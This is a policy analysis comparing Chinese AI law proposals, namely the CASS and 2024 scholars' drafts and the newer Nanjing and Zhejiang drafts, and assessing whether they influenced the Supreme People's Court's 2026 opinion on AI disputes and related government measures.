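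The two drafts differ on frontier risk in ways that the word "precautionary" describes poorly. Only the 2024 draft names general AI and alignment and makes a model's size a reason for stricter duties. The CASS draft could stop a dangerous model before it was built, but only if the regulator had already listed it. The 2024 draft addresses more directly what advanced models can do, but it mostly applies at a later stage and does not cover models that their developers give away.

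The 2024 draft is stricter on companies than the CASS draft in some ways. Its chapter on users' rights would let people reject decisions made solely by AI and ask the provider to redo them with human involvement. Article 37 would forbid employers to punish or dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI. The CASS draft contains neither rule, though it gives users a right to an explanation of AI decisions that greatly affect them.

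### What neither draft disputes

Both drafts keep state control of content. The CASS draft requires AI to follow "socialist core values", and Article 47 of the 2024 draft requires providers to prevent prohibited content and report any they find to the regulator. McLellan and colleagues, who compared the 2024 draft with version 2.0 of the CASS draft, describe the two as competing proposals but find that both defer to existing regulations and technical standards.

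Both drafts also put the government in charge of oversight, with companies and the public in supporting roles. Under Article 65 of the 2024 draft, regulators could seize equipment with their own department head's approval, without going to court. Both drafts allow only prosecutors, consumer organisations and other bodies that regulators designate to sue on behalf of large numbers of people.

The 2024 draft sets firmer limits than the CASS draft on how state bodies use AI. Under Articles 69 and 70, officials and courts may treat an AI-based decision only as a reference. Administrative uses must also be lawful, justified and proportionate. The CASS draft has no comparable restriction.

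Enforcement against state bodies is still mostly internal. If one breaks the law, Article 84 leaves it to a superior body or an AI regulator to order corrections and discipline the officials responsible. Someone the police wrongly detained because of a facial recognition error might argue that the police were a "user" at fault under Article 86. But other laws on liability take precedence over that article, and Article 84 doesn't provide for compensation. The right to reject an automated decision wouldn't help much either, because it applies against the AI's provider, not the agency using it.

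At least one drafter wanted tighter limits. In an essay in Yang and colleagues, Yang Jianjun called for particular attention to AI in law enforcement and pointed to British and EU restrictions on facial recognition as examples for Chinese lawmakers. Yang also wanted the law to prevent AI systems from giving people social ratings or detecting their emotions at work and in education. The draft Yang co-wrote contains no such bans. Article 74 allows biometric recognition for a specific and sufficiently necessary purpose, and Article 76 allows AI to produce social credit scores as long as they don't infringe people's equal access to public services or their other lawful rights.

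## Revised drafts, new drafts and the official law, April 2024 to December 2026

### The CASS draft moves towards its rival

The CASS team released version 2.0 of its bill on 16 April 2024, a month after the 2024 scholars' draft. According to MLex, the bill's drafters now came from 20 academies and universities and one company. Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025) reported that version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025, at a forum run by a research association of the China Law Society, the official body for legal scholars.

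Both revisions kept the negative list. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) says version 2.0 clearly separated permits for listed AI from registration for everything else, which was meant to spare companies excessive compliance work. Version 1.0 had already made that distinction, so version 2.0 probably changed only the emphasis. Version 3.0 still has both permits and registration, according to the abstract that Zhou and colleagues published with their translations in June 2025.

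The team conceded more on liability and open source. Version 3.0 adds a safe harbour rule for generative AI, which the 2024 scholars' draft had but version 1.0 lacked. Zhou and colleagues justify the rule by pointing to cases where the cause of harm is uncertain or many parties contributed to it. Version 3.0 also offers incentives to open-source developers, whom version 1.0 treated like any other provider, and tax incentives to smaller companies. New clauses on end users' rights bring the bill closer to the 2024 draft's chapter on that subject. The new protection for whistleblowers may matter more for frontier risk than the other changes, because employees could be the only people who know about a dangerous model before its release.

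There is less evidence about foundation models. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated proposal that would clarify when developers of open-source foundation models can train on copyrighted work. MLex's summary names no group, but the proposal was very probably version 3.0, because the article appeared on 3 April, five days after that version's release, and mentions the same safe harbour rule. The content alone would not be enough to identify the draft, since the 2024 scholars' draft also had a safe harbour and a copyright exception.

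Legal 500's 2026 guide, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, still describes the CASS draft as proposing a dedicated regulator, separate duties for foundation models and licences for high-risk activities, but doesn't specify which version it means. If it describes the latest version, the CASS team moved closer to the rival draft mainly on copyright, open source and what happens after harm occurs, and hardly at all on whether a company needs permission beforehand.

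### How separate the two camps are

Scholars connected with the CASS draft have also praised lighter rules in print. Zhu Yue of Tongji University, who helped write version 3.0, was first author of a paper on China's AI regulation in *Science* in October 2025. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) summarises the paper's argument that China's system encourages open-source innovation while keeping risks under control. The paper lists as one advantage that developers can release a model on a platform such as GitHub, or use it only for academic research, without filing it with a regulator.

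That position is closer to the 2024 scholars' draft than to version 1.0 of the CASS draft. Besides arguing for less regulation, the paper calls for international cooperation, partly so that institutions can prevent "recklessness and misuse by rapidly progressing frontier AI".

A joint signature by Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan would be stronger evidence that the camps overlap, but Xinhua names only Zhu, so its report doesn't establish whether either of them signed. Zhang did not co-write version 3.0. The evidence therefore supports an overlap in ideas and some willingness within Zhou's group to praise a lighter system, but not a merger of the two drafting teams.

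### The government's promises

Akin reported in April 2024 that the State Council planned to submit a draft AI law to the NPC Standing Committee that year. The 2023 plan was only to "prepare" a submission, and Akin may have left out a similar qualifier. No official text followed. The NPC's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both mention AI legislation, but Legal 500 found no published draft.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. According to Legal 500, the article sets no detailed duties for companies, but it gives regulators a basis in national law for further AI rules. The amendment probably made a separate AI law a little less urgent.

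Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes two work plans released on 11 May 2026. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) on the healthy development of AI, as well as legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. The Standing Committee told the bodies concerned to get on with research and drafting, and said it would schedule deliberation "as circumstances allow" (视情).

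The State Council's phrase "comprehensive legislation" could mean one statute or a broader programme of lawmaking. The State Council's emphasis on "healthy development" fits the priorities of the 2024 scholars' draft somewhat better than those of the CASS draft, although almost every Chinese policy document on AI endorses both development and safety.

Officials became a little more specific later in the year. In July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, called for faster progress on an "AI law", according to a headline in the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC deputy department head, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation as the main structure of a wider body of AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported his remarks the next day and noted that China still had no national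 AI statute.

The NDRC's involvement may be more informative than the promise to hurry, because an agency whose main job is economic development would probably write a different law from the CAC. But the NDRC's comments about the bill at a press conference don't show that it is the drafter.

### New drafts, and the case for waiting

Other universities joined the debate in 2026. On 9 April a group at Nanjing University's law school released a draft AI Basic Law. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter, puts the draft at 13 pages, compared with around 30 for each of the two older drafts. Chen Kun, the draft's lead author, had argued in 2025 for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The Nanjing draft is the basic law, so it leaves most details to later rules.

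The draft includes a list of banned uses, which version 1.0 of the CASS draft lacked. Article 25 prohibits AI for terrorism, manipulation of minors and "large-scale unlawful surveillance", among other things. The word "unlawful" weakens the last ban considerably, because surveillance that another law authorises would presumably remain legal. Four articles constrain the state's own use of AI, and the draft classifies AI in courts and administrative enforcement as high-risk.

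On frontier risk, the Nanjing draft would treat AI as high-risk if it has certain capabilities that could cause systemic harm: large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making, deep synthesis, social mobilisation and spread across borders. Most of these concern influence over information and society. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might still qualify under the separate category for threats to life, but the list suggests that the drafters were thinking more about public opinion than about loss of control.

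Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published another draft in October. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft is meant to settle whether companies may train models on an illustrator's work without permission, who is liable when a language model gives false information, and how victims of face-swapped videos can gather evidence. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said the draft protects users through specific rules, but also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. Those complaints count against a broad permit list like the one the CASS team wants.

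These groups at least agreed that China should have a general AI law. The same newsletter reports that two articles in state media disputed this in April 2026. One argued that conditions were "not ripe" for unified national legislation, and the other called a systematic law "not advisable". They objected that a single statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS law institute, where Zhou Hui also works, made a more developed case for waiting. Zhi would regulate field by field first and pass a unified law once conditions allow. Zhi argued that China already has experience with small, quick rules, and that AI's uses differ so much that one law covering all of them might contain little beyond vague principles. Lawmakers could meanwhile learn what works from court cases and local experiments. In the next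 three to five years, Zhi would clarify liability and move some existing duties, such as algorithm filing and safety assessment, from ministry rules into higher-level law.

The drawback of waiting is that some problems span several fields. A general-purpose model can be used in a hospital, a bank and a toy, and rules for each of those products may come too late to influence how the developer trained the model. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, wanted the law to focus on an overall framework that allocates decision-making powers and sets procedures. That would address these problems without requiring legislators to predict every use.

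Zhi's position also doesn't fit the usual view of CASS as favouring strict, centralised regulation. Zhang Linghan's position is equally hard to classify. Two years after leading the work on a complete bill, she praised China's targeted rules in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) and suggested that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design". But she also described those rules as steps towards "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework". She had argued in 2024 for a law of general principles, so she seems to still want a comprehensive law but be willing to wait for it.

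### The Supreme People's Court opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the most important official text on AI liability so far, a 24-article opinion to guide lower courts in AI disputes (*关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*). Several of its rules resemble those in the 2024 scholars' draft, so it is the best available test of whether that draft had any influence.

| | 2024 scholars' draft | Court opinion | Civil Code |
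|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Provider pays if it failed in its duties | Fault, unless a statute sets another standard | Fault (Article 1165) |
| Presumption of fault | Providers of critical AI | Only where a statute already requires it | Only in specified cases |
| Notice rule | Infringement by users | Infringement by users, and harmful output that the AI produces unprompted | Infringement by users of internet services (Article 1195) |
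| Free, open-source work | Excluded from the law | Possible relief for code modules, if the developer discloses functions and risks | No specific rule |

The resemblance on fault is the weakest evidence. Article 3 of the opinion expressly applies the Civil Code's ordinary rule and omits the presumption of fault that distinguished the scholars' proposals. The court couldn't easily have adopted that presumption because the Civil Code requires it to have a basis in statute, which a future AI law could still provide.

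A customer injured by a household assistant's bad advice would therefore probably have to prove fault, unless the court treated the assistant as a defective product. The opinion does help with evidence. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (Cheng Zijiao, 2026) explains that if a company holds relevant records and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's claim that the records would hurt the company's case. This reduces part of the problem a presumption of fault would solve, but the customer still has to make a case.

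The opinion's notice rule may also come from the Civil Code, though it looks more like borrowing from the 2024 draft. Both the opinion and the draft would have a provider block offending prompts, which the Code doesn't mention. But the Code already requires internet platforms to delete or block infringing material after a notice, and blocking prompts is the obvious equivalent for a chatbot. The opinion also requires the notice to contain preliminary evidence and the claimant's real identity, as Article 1195 of the Code does.

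The court's own explanation supports this. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) reports that the drafting group considered generative AI similar enough to older internet services to apply the existing rule by analogy. Cheng quotes a practical reason from Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office: providers can't predict every prompt or check every output, but they can act once notified.

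Relief for open-source developers is harder to trace to the Code. The opinion lets courts spare someone who provides some of the code modules needed for AI development on a free and open-source basis and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. The 2024 draft's exclusion doesn't require this disclosure. The court may have taken the general idea from the scholars, but it didn't copy the rule in that draft. Later versions of the CASS draft also deal with open source and are at least as plausible a source.

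Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, defended the relief in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), arguing that developers who give software away can't control what others do with it. Han Xuzhi had made much the same argument for the 2024 draft. This shows that the argument was common among legal scholars, but not that one drafter persuaded the court.

The relief may also be narrower than its supporters hope. It covers "some" code modules, which might not include a complete model. In *最高院出台新规* (2026), the lawyer You Yunting assumes that it does cover models and checks the licences of several leading Chinese ones. The licences for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 disclaim responsibility but don't explain the models' functions or safety risks, so You Yunting doubts that they meet the condition. If courts read the clause strictly, it could push developers to publish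 more about their models' risks. The 2024 draft's blanket exclusion gives them no such incentive.

### Whether the scholars influenced the court

The known drafting history contains no direct link to either expert draft. The court set up its drafting group in 2025. According to People's Court Daily, the group studied foreign legislation, earlier cases and questions from judges, and consulted local courts, industry, government departments and experts. Neither the newspaper nor the court's announcement names the experts or mentions a scholars' draft. The changes the newspaper traces, such as added protection for the dead against AI imitations, came from the court's own adjudication committee.

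That doesn't rule out influence. Zhang Linghan and other drafters advise official bodies, and one of them could have been among the unnamed experts. But the simpler explanation for most of the overlap is that the scholars and the judges both started from the Civil Code. In *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, describes the opinion as adapting existing law to new situations rather than creating separate rules. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) also traces the opinion to existing statutes.

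Copyright is a useful comparison because the scholars wanted a rule that existing law didn't clearly provide. The 2024 draft would let developers train on copyrighted work under certain conditions, and the 2025 proposal that MLex reported also addressed fair use. The court adopted no such exception. Li Jian, the judge who heads its intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily (2026) that views had split so sharply during drafting that the court left the question open. The scholars' draft therefore matches the court's opinion more closely where the Civil Code already offered an answer than where the scholars needed to change the law. This pattern fits a shared source better than strong influence, although a court has less freedom than a legislature to adopt new rules.

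### What officials have not taken up

The permit list and the National AI Office, the two boldest proposals in the CASS draft, have made no visible progress. Legal 500 describes a system in which the CAC leads and other agencies supervise AI in their own areas, with no dedicated AI regulator. The CAC has instead focused on enforcing existing duties. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against companies that had failed to file their services, label AI-generated content or review it properly. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree. Legal 500's survey of current rules also mentions no class similar to critical AI in the 2024 draft.

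The nearest official counterpart to a permit is ethics review. Under measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026, universities, research institutes and companies must have an ethics committee review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects, which Legal 500 says include highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings, also need a second review by outside experts. Unlike the 2024 scholars' draft, the measures cover research before there is any product.

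Like the CASS draft, they require a project to be checked before work begins, and Zhou Hui's team was studying ethics review when it wrote version 1.0. But the institution's own committee, or a service centre the institution hires, usually makes the first decision. Under the CASS draft, a government regulator with no stake in the project would decide. A company racing to build a more capable model would have much less to fear from its own committee than from that regulator.
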